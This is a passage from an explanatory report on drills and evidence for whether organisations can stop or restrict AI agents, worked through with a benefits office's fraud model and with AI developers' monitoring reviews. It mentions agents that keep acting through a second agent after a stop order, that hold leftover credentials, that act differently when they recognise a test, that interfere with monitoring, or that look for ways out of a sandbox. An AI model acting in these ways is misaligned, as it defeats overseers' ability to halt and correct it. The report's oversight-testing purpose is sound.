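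An agent may also have handed part of its work to another agent. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* describes a hypothetical case in which a military operator suspends an AI system's authority to redirect shipments. The main screen acknowledges the order, but a second agent keeps redirecting shipments through a separate service. A tester who relied on the acknowledgement would wrongly record a pass.

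The benefits office could run a stand-down drill with several copies of its payment agent.

1. Engineers set up invented claims and dummy accounts, then give the agents a shared task that takes several hours and requires them to pass work to each other.
2. Halfway through, the duty manager orders them all to stop.
3. From a separate machine, an engineer tries every credential the agents held, including any they created during the task.
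4. Someone checks records that the agents can't edit, such as network logs and the test bank account. They check again an hour later and the next morning, after any scheduled jobs have run.
5. Caseworkers find the half-finished claims and complete them by hand.

The office passes if every credential stops working within 15 minutes, no new work starts after the order, and staff can account for every unfinished claim. The last check is easy to leave out, but without it a claim split between two agents could disappear from both queues.

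Large teams of agents need very reliable controls. If each of 1,200 agents has a 99.9 percent chance of stopping, and they fail independently, the chance that all of them stop is only about 30 percent (0.999^1200). A shared control, such as a single gateway to the model, avoids this problem, but if it fails, every agent keeps running, so the drill should include a case in which the shared control is broken.

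The proposal would have organisations give agents no system access until they are sure the agents will stop. Taken literally, this is circular, because nobody can test removing access that an agent never had. Testing with dummy accounts avoids most of this problem. But no drill can make an organisation completely sure, so organisations should expand access in steps and run a new drill before each one.

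### Planning the benefits office's exercise

The benefits office chooses a live exercise on a copy of the fraud model, using its own staff, its ordinary phones and the real software company. It wants to find out whether, after receiving a vague complaint, it can pay the claimant by noon the next day and reach the other people with the same problem by that evening. The copy contains 400 invented claims, including 12 that the model wrongly holds because of the update. It also includes the overnight payment job, which pays into the office's own bank accounts.

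Most players do their usual jobs. They know there will be an exercise in the first half of February, but not which day. Following NIST's guide, the office appoints an exercise director, two controllers who release new information, and data collectors who sit with each team and record times. Simulators play the people outside the office: a welfare adviser, a journalist and a claimant. An engineer from the software company helps write the technical details and then stays out of the exercise.

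The controllers work from a timed script that gives each message's sender, recipient, channel and exact wording. CISA (2023) gives its planner handbook only to exercise planners, and the office should restrict its script in the same way. The scenario can be short. Grance and colleagues warn that players tend to spend their time picking apart a long one.

On Tuesday 2 February, the script runs like this.

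| Time | New information | What the players should do |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | A welfare adviser phones about two clients with payments on hold. Both work irregular hours, but one may have forgotten to report a shift. | Pass on all the facts and open an investigation |
| 10:00 | A caseworker tells IT support that holds have "felt odd" since the update. | Connect this with the adviser's call |
| 10:30 | The head of benefits stops answering her phone. | Let the duty manager restrict the model without her |
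| 12:15 | The company replies that the model is working normally and that its accuracy has improved. | Keep the restriction, save the evidence and demand a rollback |
| 13:00 | A journalist asks whether AI has cut off 200 shift workers, and wants an answer within an hour. | Explain what the office knows and doesn't know |
| 14:15 | A claimant appeals by phone and sends a payslip. Her rent is due on Wednesday. | Give the case to a new reviewer and tell the quality team |
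| 15:30 | A caller who claims to work for the company says the fault is fixed and asks office IT to restore the model. | Refuse without a written order from the head of benefits |

The adviser's call is deliberately ambiguous because real complaints usually are ambiguous. The company's reply is more realistic than a flat lie, since its model may well have become more accurate across all its customers, few of whom have many claimants with irregular hours. The office has to act on its own evidence without first settling the dispute over the model's overall accuracy.

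The office writes down its pass marks before the exercise. Otherwise, a manager could decide afterwards that 45 minutes was a reasonable time. Someone who is not taking part should set the marks, based on the contract, the date each payment is due and how fast harm would grow.

The board can have its own shorter session. *The Board's Role in an AI Incident* (Brown, 2026) recommends exercises that test when an incident should reach the board, how its committees decide, and whether the organisation has the documents to explain itself.

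### Protecting claimants and telling the drill from a real event

Grance and colleagues make the exercise director responsible for ending the exercise immediately if a real emergency occurs. The office should also let any player stop it by saying an agreed phrase, such as "real event, stop the exercise". The director must stop it if an invented claim appears in the live payment system or a real payment runs late. A second duty manager, who isn't playing, handles any real incident that day. Only four of the 20 caseworkers take part, so the others can keep processing real claims.

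People can mistake material from an exercise for evidence of a real emergency. On 9 November 1979, a recording of a simulated missile attack was mistakenly sent beyond the headquarters of the US and Canada's air defence command, and American aircraft took off in response. *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order*, an article in Eurasia Review, says built-in checks exposed the error in less than six minutes and warns that AI tools could make such errors more likely. One tool might summarise an exercise report but leave out the label marking it as an exercise, and others might repeat the summary, so that an officer sees three matching reports of something that never happened.

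The benefits office could have a similar leak if an email assistant told the city's mayor that AI was withholding shift workers' pay. Every exercise message needs a label that survives copying and forwarding, because a warning at the top of the first email wouldn't be enough. Every invented claim needs a claim number that the live system rejects. Logins for the exercise should work only on the copy of the system and expire when the exercise ends. The press officer sends the reply meant for the journalist to a controller, so that the invented story doesn't reach a newspaper.

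Staff may also mistake a real event for part of the drill. If a welfare adviser phones at 11:00 about a real client, the call handler has probably guessed by then that a drill is under way and may not take the call seriously. Players should treat every call as real unless the controllers, reached on a number everyone already has, confirm that it is in the script. That evening, someone who didn't play checks that none of the day's real calls were missed.

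An unannounced drill needs the same protections, plus advance warning for outsiders who might act on it, such as the bank. It should never involve a real claimant's payment, because that person hasn't agreed to take part and may need the money that day.

### The score sheet

Here is how the day might go.

| Step | Pass mark | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open an investigation | 45 minutes after the first call | 70 minutes | Fail |
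| Link the wrong holds to the update | 60 minutes after opening | 55 minutes | Pass |
| Order a restriction | 30 minutes after that finding | 45 minutes | Fail |
| Stop the model's flags from holding any payment | 15 minutes after the order | 12 minutes for new claims, but the overnight job imposed a hold at 2:00 a.m. | Fail |
| Save the model version, settings and list of holds | Before any rollback | Done at 12:40 | Pass |
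| Demand a rollback | 30 minutes after the company's denial | 110 minutes | Fail |
| Answer the journalist accurately | 60 minutes after the call | 40 minutes, but the answer was false | Fail |
| Decide the appeal | 2 hours after the claimant phones | 65 minutes | Pass |
| Get the money to the claimant | Noon on Wednesday | 10:00 a.m. on Thursday | Fail |
| Refuse to restore the model without a written order | No restart | Office IT refused | Pass |
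| Find the other 11 people affected by the update and release their payments | At least 9 by 5:00 p.m. on Wednesday | 10 | Pass |

The office passed five of the 11 steps, but the total is a poor guide to how serious the problems are. The duty manager took 15 minutes too long to restrict the model. At 0.3 extra wrong holds an hour, that delay would have harmed almost nobody. But according to the data collector's notes, the manager spent most of the 45 minutes trying to reach the head of benefits because she didn't know she had the power to restrict the model herself. The same mistake would have been far worse with the payment agent.

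The demand for a rollback exposed a gap in the authority table. The table assigns this decision to the head of benefits and lists the on-call manager as her stand-in out of hours, but it lists nobody for a weekday when she is away. The phone tests missed the gap because they covered only the people listed in the table. Everyone waited until she reappeared at 14:00.

The most serious failure resulted from the combined actions of two teams. The restriction stopped the model from holding new claims, and office IT reported success at 12:02. Because the appeals reviewer had heard about the restriction, she released the claimant's payment without having the model score the claim again. At 2:00 a.m. the overnight job found the old fraud flag still on file and put the payment back on hold. Separate tests might have missed this problem, since a test of the restriction alone might have used only new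 claims, and in a normal trial appeal the reviewer would have cleared the old score. The office reported that it had contained the fault in about three hours, but the last wrong hold came 17 hours after the first call.

The press officer told the journalist that no claimant had lost money. He had asked the duty manager, who knew about the restriction but not about the payments already on hold. The press officer could just as quickly have given the true answer that the office was still checking.

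### Repairs and retests

Grance and colleagues recommend holding a debrief as soon as the exercise ends, while people still remember what they were thinking. The director asks each team what information it had when it made a decision and what it was waiting for. The answers often reveal a cause that can't be seen in the recorded times, such as the duty manager's belief that she needed permission. The office then writes a report that compares the results with the pass marks.

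Many exercises lose their value at this point. NIST's guide suggests only that someone "might assign action items" after the report. An action with no owner can go undone for years, and editing the plan may not fix the failure. Each failure therefore needs a named owner, a repair date and a retest. The table gives job titles, but the office's own copy should include names.

| Failure | Repair | Owner | Repair due | Retest |
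|---|---|---|---|---|
| The overnight job restored a hold | Make the job obey restrictions, and require reviewers to rescore every successful appeal | Head of IT | 5 February | Restrict the copy and follow an appealed payment to the bank by 9 February |
| Nobody could demand a rollback | Name a daytime stand-in for the head of benefits | Director | 4 February | The stand-in demands a practice rollback by 24 February |
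| The duty manager waited for permission | Teach every duty manager which decisions are theirs | Head of benefits | 12 February | Surprise calls to all of them by 26 February |
| The first call led nowhere for 70 minutes | Add a question about possible AI faults to the call form | Contact centre manager | 12 February | Two planted calls by 26 February |
| The press reply was false | Have the quality team check facts before any reply goes out | Head of communications | 12 February | A mock journalist calls by 10 March |

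The first row covers two failed steps because the overnight job caused both. The repair it lists is also the most urgent, since the live payment software probably has the same fault. Office IT should check the live system that morning, without waiting for the report, and switch off the overnight check if necessary.

Someone other than the owner should run each retest, and the failure should stay open until a retest passes. The details need to change each time, because if the next planted call is also about irregular hours, the call handler may pass it on only because they recognise the story. A call about claimants with two surnames would test whether the new form works. The office should also repeat any step that depends on the repair, because a change to the overnight job could stop ordinary payments from going out.

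Some repairs will miss their dates, perhaps because the software company has to do part of the work. The owner then tells the director, who either sets a new date in writing or limits the system until the repair is ready. If the overnight job fails its retest, the office should keep the overnight check switched off, because with the check on, it can't rely on either a restriction or a successful appeal to get the next claimant paid.

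## What the records of drills and real incidents prove

If the overnight job passes its retest in February, the benefits office will know that one restriction held for one night on a copy of the system. That won't be enough evidence for the director to tell the city council that the office can stop its fraud model whenever it needs to, and it isn't obvious how many successful nights would be.

### Six kinds of evidence

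Auditors who check a company's financial controls give the least weight to an employee's word that a control works and the most weight to carrying out the control again themselves. The table ranks evidence about a response path in a similar order, from weakest to strongest, using the power to restrict the fraud model as the example.

| Evidence | What it rules out | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
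| Written policy | Nobody has thought about restricting the model | Nobody holds the power, or the control doesn't exist |
| Named holder | Nobody is responsible | The holder is unreachable, locked out or unaware of the role |
| Tabletop record | The people in the room disagree about who decides | The logins and controls don't work |
| Timed live test | The control was missing or broken that day, on that version | The test left out the fault that matters |
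| Real use | The control works only in drills | It fails next time, or nobody uses it |
| Live test by outsiders | Insiders chose or graded the test to suit themselves | The outsiders couldn't reach the weak part, or it has changed since |

Policies are weak evidence partly because of how companies word them. OpenAI writes in its Frontier Governance Framework that after an incident it "may also conduct a retrospective if needed". The company could comply with that sentence without ever reviewing an incident.

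Knowing who holds the power to stop a system is only slightly better evidence that the power works. OpenAI's safety panel can halt a release, but outsiders don't know whether that power works because the panel's chair cited confidentiality when asked if it had ever needed to use it, according to The Independent.

Real uses are convincing because staff acted under real pressure, but a list of them omits the times staff should have acted and didn't. If the fraud model needed restricting eight times last year and the office restricted it only three times, the list would show three prompt restrictions and none of the five misses. In a study of AI incidents, Perez found 340 in which a stop was available and nobody used it.

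The last row ranks highest only if the outsiders test the same power in the same way. An outsider who reads the policy has no better evidence than the policy itself. Even a good outside test of the alarms doesn't show whether the duty manager will act on one, and the office's own timed stop is better evidence of that.

### What a good record holds

A record should let someone who wasn't there work out what happened and repeat the test. Here is one for the restriction in the February exercise.

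| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Order | Restrict the model: flags only advise caseworkers |
| Who gave it and who carried it out | Duty manager; office IT |
| Authority | The authority table lets a duty manager order this alone |
| Times on Tuesday | First call 9:00; investigation opened 10:10; update identified 11:05; order 11:50; restriction reported 12:02 |
| Last harmful action | Payment hold at 2:00 a.m. on Wednesday |
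| System | Exercise copy, with the faulty update and the live payment software |
| What kept running | Scoring and ordinary payments, as planned; the overnight check, by mistake |
| What the office restored | Payments to the claimant who appealed and ten others; the model stayed restricted |
| What the office changed afterwards | Overnight job to obey restrictions by 5 February; retest by 9 February |

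Staff are most likely to leave out the entry for the last harmful action. Without it, the record would show a restriction that took 12 minutes and worked.

Each response time needs a definition as well as a number. The 168-minute stop time for OpenAI's September training run counts the final two and a half hours from when a person began looking at the alert. *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*, an article on the Spanish-language technology site Diario TI, appears to do the same. CIOL counts those hours from the alert, which it puts at about 12 minutes, so its total is 162 minutes. The six-minute difference hardly matters there, but an office with a 15-minute target could turn a failure into a pass by starting the clock later.

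The record should also connect each change to the failure it is meant to fix. OpenAI promised to close the operational gaps that the September run exposed, and in November it announced Control Room, its central system for stopping research jobs. But as Diario TI points out, the announcement doesn't explicitly link the system to that run. Readers therefore can't tell whether OpenAI considers Control Room the fix, or what test would show that the fix worked.

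Nobody should be able to change the record later. OpenAI has recommended keeping transcripts of AI agents' work in write-once storage, according to The Indian Express. The same storage would suit the notes people make during an incident, because managers have their own reasons to alter a timeline.

Finally, the office needs a record of decisions not to act, including which duty manager dismissed an alarm and why. Someone should also review a random sample of reports that nobody escalated. Without one, an organisation can count its false alarms but has little idea what it missed. OpenAI does something similar, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*. It looks more closely at activity that a first set of detectors flags as suspicious, plus a random 5 percent of the traffic they did not flag.

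### How much a run of clean drills proves

Suppose the restriction fails with probability p each time someone tries it, and that one drill's result has no effect on another's. The chance that n drills in a row succeed is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound, which was 14 percent for the 20 successful phone calls earlier, is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

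upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than about ten drills, this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Clean drills in a row | Upper bound on the failure rate | Shortcut (3/n) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 75% |
| 12 | 22% | 25% |
| 59 | Just under 5% | 5.1% |
| 299 | 1% | 1% |

An office that drills monthly and has no failures in a year could still have a restriction that fails more than one time in five. This doesn't make such a high failure rate likely, and the true rate may be close to zero. A single failure among the 12 drills would raise the upper bound on the failure rate to about 34 percent.

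The office can't afford 59 full exercises, which would cost about $700,000 at $12,000 each. But 59 surprise phone calls with a login check, at half an hour each, would cost about $1,200. With the calls, the office can show fairly well that its duty managers answer, know their powers and can log in, but it will still have little evidence that the whole response path works. The director shouldn't quote the results of the calls as if they covered the whole path.

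Full exercises are still worth running because they are a good way to find particular faults. The office learned that the overnight job ignored restrictions without needing a sample of 59.

### Why drills are easier than real events

The formula assumes that drills are independent, but they rarely are. Suppose the office's 12 drills involve four duty managers, three times each. If each manager either knows that she can restrict the model or doesn't, her second and third drills add almost no information about whether she knows. The office then has closer to four tests than 12, and with four tests the upper bound is 53 percent instead of 22 percent.

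Staff also learn from drills. A manager who gets a surprise call on Monday will probably tell her colleagues, so Tuesday's call is easier. This helps the office prepare, but it makes Tuesday's result weaker evidence of how staff would handle a real surprise. Varying the people, days and faults makes each drill more informative. Drills from before a major update may also be out of date, since the update could have broken the control, so the office should restart its count of drills for a technical control whenever the system around it changes.

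The person who writes a drill knows what the fault is. The fault starts at a clear point, evidence of it exists, and everyone knows the exercise will end by evening. In a real incident, the duty manager may spend a day unsure whether anything is wrong.

Replaying an old incident avoids some of this artificiality, but the monitors being tested may have been changed in response to that incident. OpenAI replayed the agents' recorded behaviour from the Hugging Face break-in and claims that its current monitors would have given more than a day's warning. It had expanded those monitors because of the break-in, so they should do well on the replay. The company has published no independent validation of the claim, according to Diario TI.

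The September run is better evidence about detection because nobody staged it and the alert still came within minutes. It also exposed the confusion over whether to stop the run. A replay that ends with an alert can't reveal such confusion because nobody has to decide what to do next.

OpenAI has also used replays to decide whether to restore a system. Before redeploying an internal model built for long tasks, it replayed a small set of cases in which the model had taken actions it shouldn't have. The new safeguards caught considerably more of them, and OpenAI described all the ones they missed as minor. Requiring a replay test before a restart is sensible, and better than relying on a manager's impression that the problem is fixed, but the test is weaker evidence about kinds of failure that nobody has seen yet.

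AI agents may also recognise that a drill is a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models prone to reasoning about what a test is meant to check. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, which surprised the researchers. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in real use. The benefits office's stand-down drill, which uses dummy bank accounts, could therefore make the payment agents look better or worse than they are. It should still help the office compare one version of the agents with the next.

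### How often to test

Many controls fail without anyone noticing. A duty manager leaves and her replacement never gets a login, or a credential expires on an unused account. The control then stays broken until someone tests it or needs it.

Safety engineers have a simple approximation for this. If hidden failures occur at a rate of λ per year and the organisation tests every T years, the average chance that the control fails when someone needs it is

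λ × T ÷ 2

A fraction λT of the intervals between tests will contain a hidden failure. On average, the failure occurs halfway through the interval, so the control is broken for the remaining half.

Suppose five people hold powers under the authority table and each stays for four years. The office then has an average of 1.25 handovers a year. If one handover in six leaves the newcomer unable to act, the office has about 0.2 hidden failures a year. The average chance of failure is 0.1 with yearly tests (0.2 × 1 ÷ 2) and 0.025 with quarterly tests (0.2 × 0.25 ÷ 2).

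The approximation assumes that λT is well below 1, that failures occur at random times, and that staff immediately repair whatever a test finds. It also assumes that the test can find every failure, which is often wrong. Suppose quarterly phone calls find 80 percent of hidden failures, and the rest are found only in a full exercise every five years. The first group contributes 0.02 to the chance of failure (0.16 × 0.25 ÷ 2), and the second contributes 0.1 (0.04 × 5 ÷ 2). The total is 0.12, almost five times what the office would calculate if it assumed the calls found every failure.

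More phone calls would barely help, but holding the full exercise every year would cut the second contribution to 0.02 and the total to 0.04. This is the best statistical argument for combining frequent simple tests with a yearly exercise.

Expiry dates are predictable, so they need different treatment from random failures. If an unused login expires after 90 days and the office tests it once a year, immediately after renewing it, the login won't work for about three-quarters of the year. The office can put the expiry date in a calendar, or connect the emergency control to the login that managers use every day.

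### What organisations publish

Someone outside an organisation would want to know how often and how quickly it has stopped its systems, how many of those stops were false alarms, and how appeals turned out. There doesn't seem to be a reliable count of the developers and deployers that publish such figures. ISACA's poll doesn't supply this information, because it recorded what professionals believed about their own organisations.

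Some figures have become public after something went wrong. OpenAI published how long its September stop took, and the UK AI Security Institute did the same for its July incident. In other cases the law required disclosure, as with Medicare Advantage insurers' appeal results. Figures from incidents are useful, but a reader can't tell how typical those incidents were.

OpenAI's *Control Room* gives the 35-second maximum. CIOL notes that the company has not published a history of stops or false alarms, and has not established that Control Room alone would have prevented the earlier incidents.

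The claim would be much easier to judge if OpenAI published a few numbers. If it reported 40 independent stops and all took less than 35 seconds, the upper bound on its failure rate would be about 7 percent. If half of those stops were false alarms, that could mean either that the monitoring was poor or that staff are willing to stop a job before they are certain. Publishing the harm each false alarm caused would help readers tell which.

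The benefits office could publish a one-page summary of its results each year. It might report that it tested the restriction 12 times, that one test failed, and that the slowest successful test took 40 minutes. It would also report how many real restrictions it imposed, how many proved unnecessary, and how long claimants who won appeals waited for the money to reach their accounts. The failed test should stay on the page, with the date the fault was fixed.

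### Tests by outsiders

The most detailed outside tests so far have examined monitoring. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes the access METR and Redwood had during their three-week test at OpenAI. The two evaluators could read the company's internal code, its documentation, and the instructions it gives its monitors, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI staff accompanied them on site and that their work devices never left the building.

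METR's 2026 review found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI said the findings had helped it strengthen its production safeguards. It also said it had since fixed every vulnerability affecting them, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

METR (2026) reported in March that a similar exercise at Anthropic had also found new weaknesses. Anthropic has fixed some of them, and METR judged that none severely undermined the main claims in the risk report it was checking. At both companies, outsiders with deep access for a few weeks found problems that the company hadn't fixed. That is a good reason to invite them, though two reviews aren't enough to establish how often outsiders find such problems.

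Neither result measures a response path from start to finish. The OpenAI review examined how much of the agents' work the company monitors and whether agents could interfere with the monitoring, but not how long a manager takes to act on an alert. It also covered the monitoring as it stood on 21 July, when OpenAI was already expanding it. A reader in December therefore has evidence of old gaps and OpenAI's statement that it closed them. The evaluators should run the retest, just as the benefits office has someone other than the owner check each repair.

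Internal and outside testing tend to find different failures. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company continually has teams of its strongest models look for ways out of its research environment. Because this testing is constant, it should quickly find the kinds of failure the models are looking for. Outsiders test less often, but they may notice a failure that nobody inside the company thought to look for.

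The evaluators worked at OpenAI by invitation. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators access similar to that of employees, according to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*. The arrangement is firmer in financial auditing, where the PCAOB, which oversees US auditors, inspects firms every year if they audit more than 100 public companies and generally inspects smaller firms at least every three years. It planned to choose more audits at random to make inspections harder to predict, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to PCAOB Inspections* (2021).

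An AI inspector with similar powers could turn up in any week it chose, pick a system and ask the person on duty to restrict it. The developer could test all its controls and have the inspector repeat a random few, much as auditors under PCAOB's *AS 2201* examine management's own assessment of whether its financial controls work. California's executive order on emergency shutoffs calls for independent verification, which gives the state a chance to try something like this.

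The benefits office could exchange testers with the benefits office in a neighbouring city for two days a year instead of relying on METR. Staff there know how the work goes wrong and have no reason to protect the person who bought the model. The exchange would be less independent if each office expected a favourable report in return, so the testers should send their results to the other city's auditor.

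### Secrecy, cost and tests for show

Companies have understandable reasons to keep these records private. An attacker who knew that nobody answered alerts on Sundays could choose to attack then. The Straits Times reports that AI companies also worry that evaluators working inside their offices could carry secrets to rivals. These concerns justify withholding unrepaired weaknesses and the details of how monitoring works, but they are much weaker reasons to withhold the number of false alarms or how long it took to stop systems last year. OpenAI's safety panel, for example, could publish how many releases it had delayed without naming them.

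The terms METR and Redwood accepted for the monitoring review protect secrets but prevent readers from judging what is missing. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is better because it lets Apollo explain how redactions affect its conclusions. A regulator, or in the office's case the city's auditor, could read the full report in private.

Monitoring can use substantial computing power. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring used roughly 20 percent as much as the model activity being monitored. Tests cost extra, but an organisation can estimate their value.

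In the earlier example, moving from yearly to quarterly tests cut the chance of failure by 0.075. Suppose the office needs to restrict the fraud model once a year, and a failed restriction would let a faulty model run for another week and do $6,000 of harm. The three extra tests then save about $450 a year, or $150 each. This would pay for a phone call and a login check, but not a $12,000 exercise. For the payment agent, where a failed stop might cost $500,000, the same calculation gives $12,500 per test, just enough for a full exercise every quarter. The office should therefore spend most of its testing budget on the payment agent, even if the fraud model gets more press attention.

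The objection that organisations will test for show is harder to answer. A manager who wants a clean record can choose an easy fault, schedule the drill for a quiet morning and warn the right people. If a control fails 10 percent of the time, the chance of 40 successes in a row is 1.5 percent (0.9^40). An office that reports such a run either has a very good control or runs easy drills, and readers can't tell which from the success rate.

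One remedy is to test the drill itself by having an outsider secretly disable a duty manager's login on the exercise copy, then check whether the next drill reports a failure. If the drill passes anyway, its earlier passes mean very little. Outsiders can also choose the dates and faults, which removes the easiest ways to cheat.

If every failed drill brings a fine or a bad headline, managers will make the drills easier. Regulators would get more honest records if they accepted failures that an organisation reports and repairs, and fined it for overdue repairs and skipped retests.
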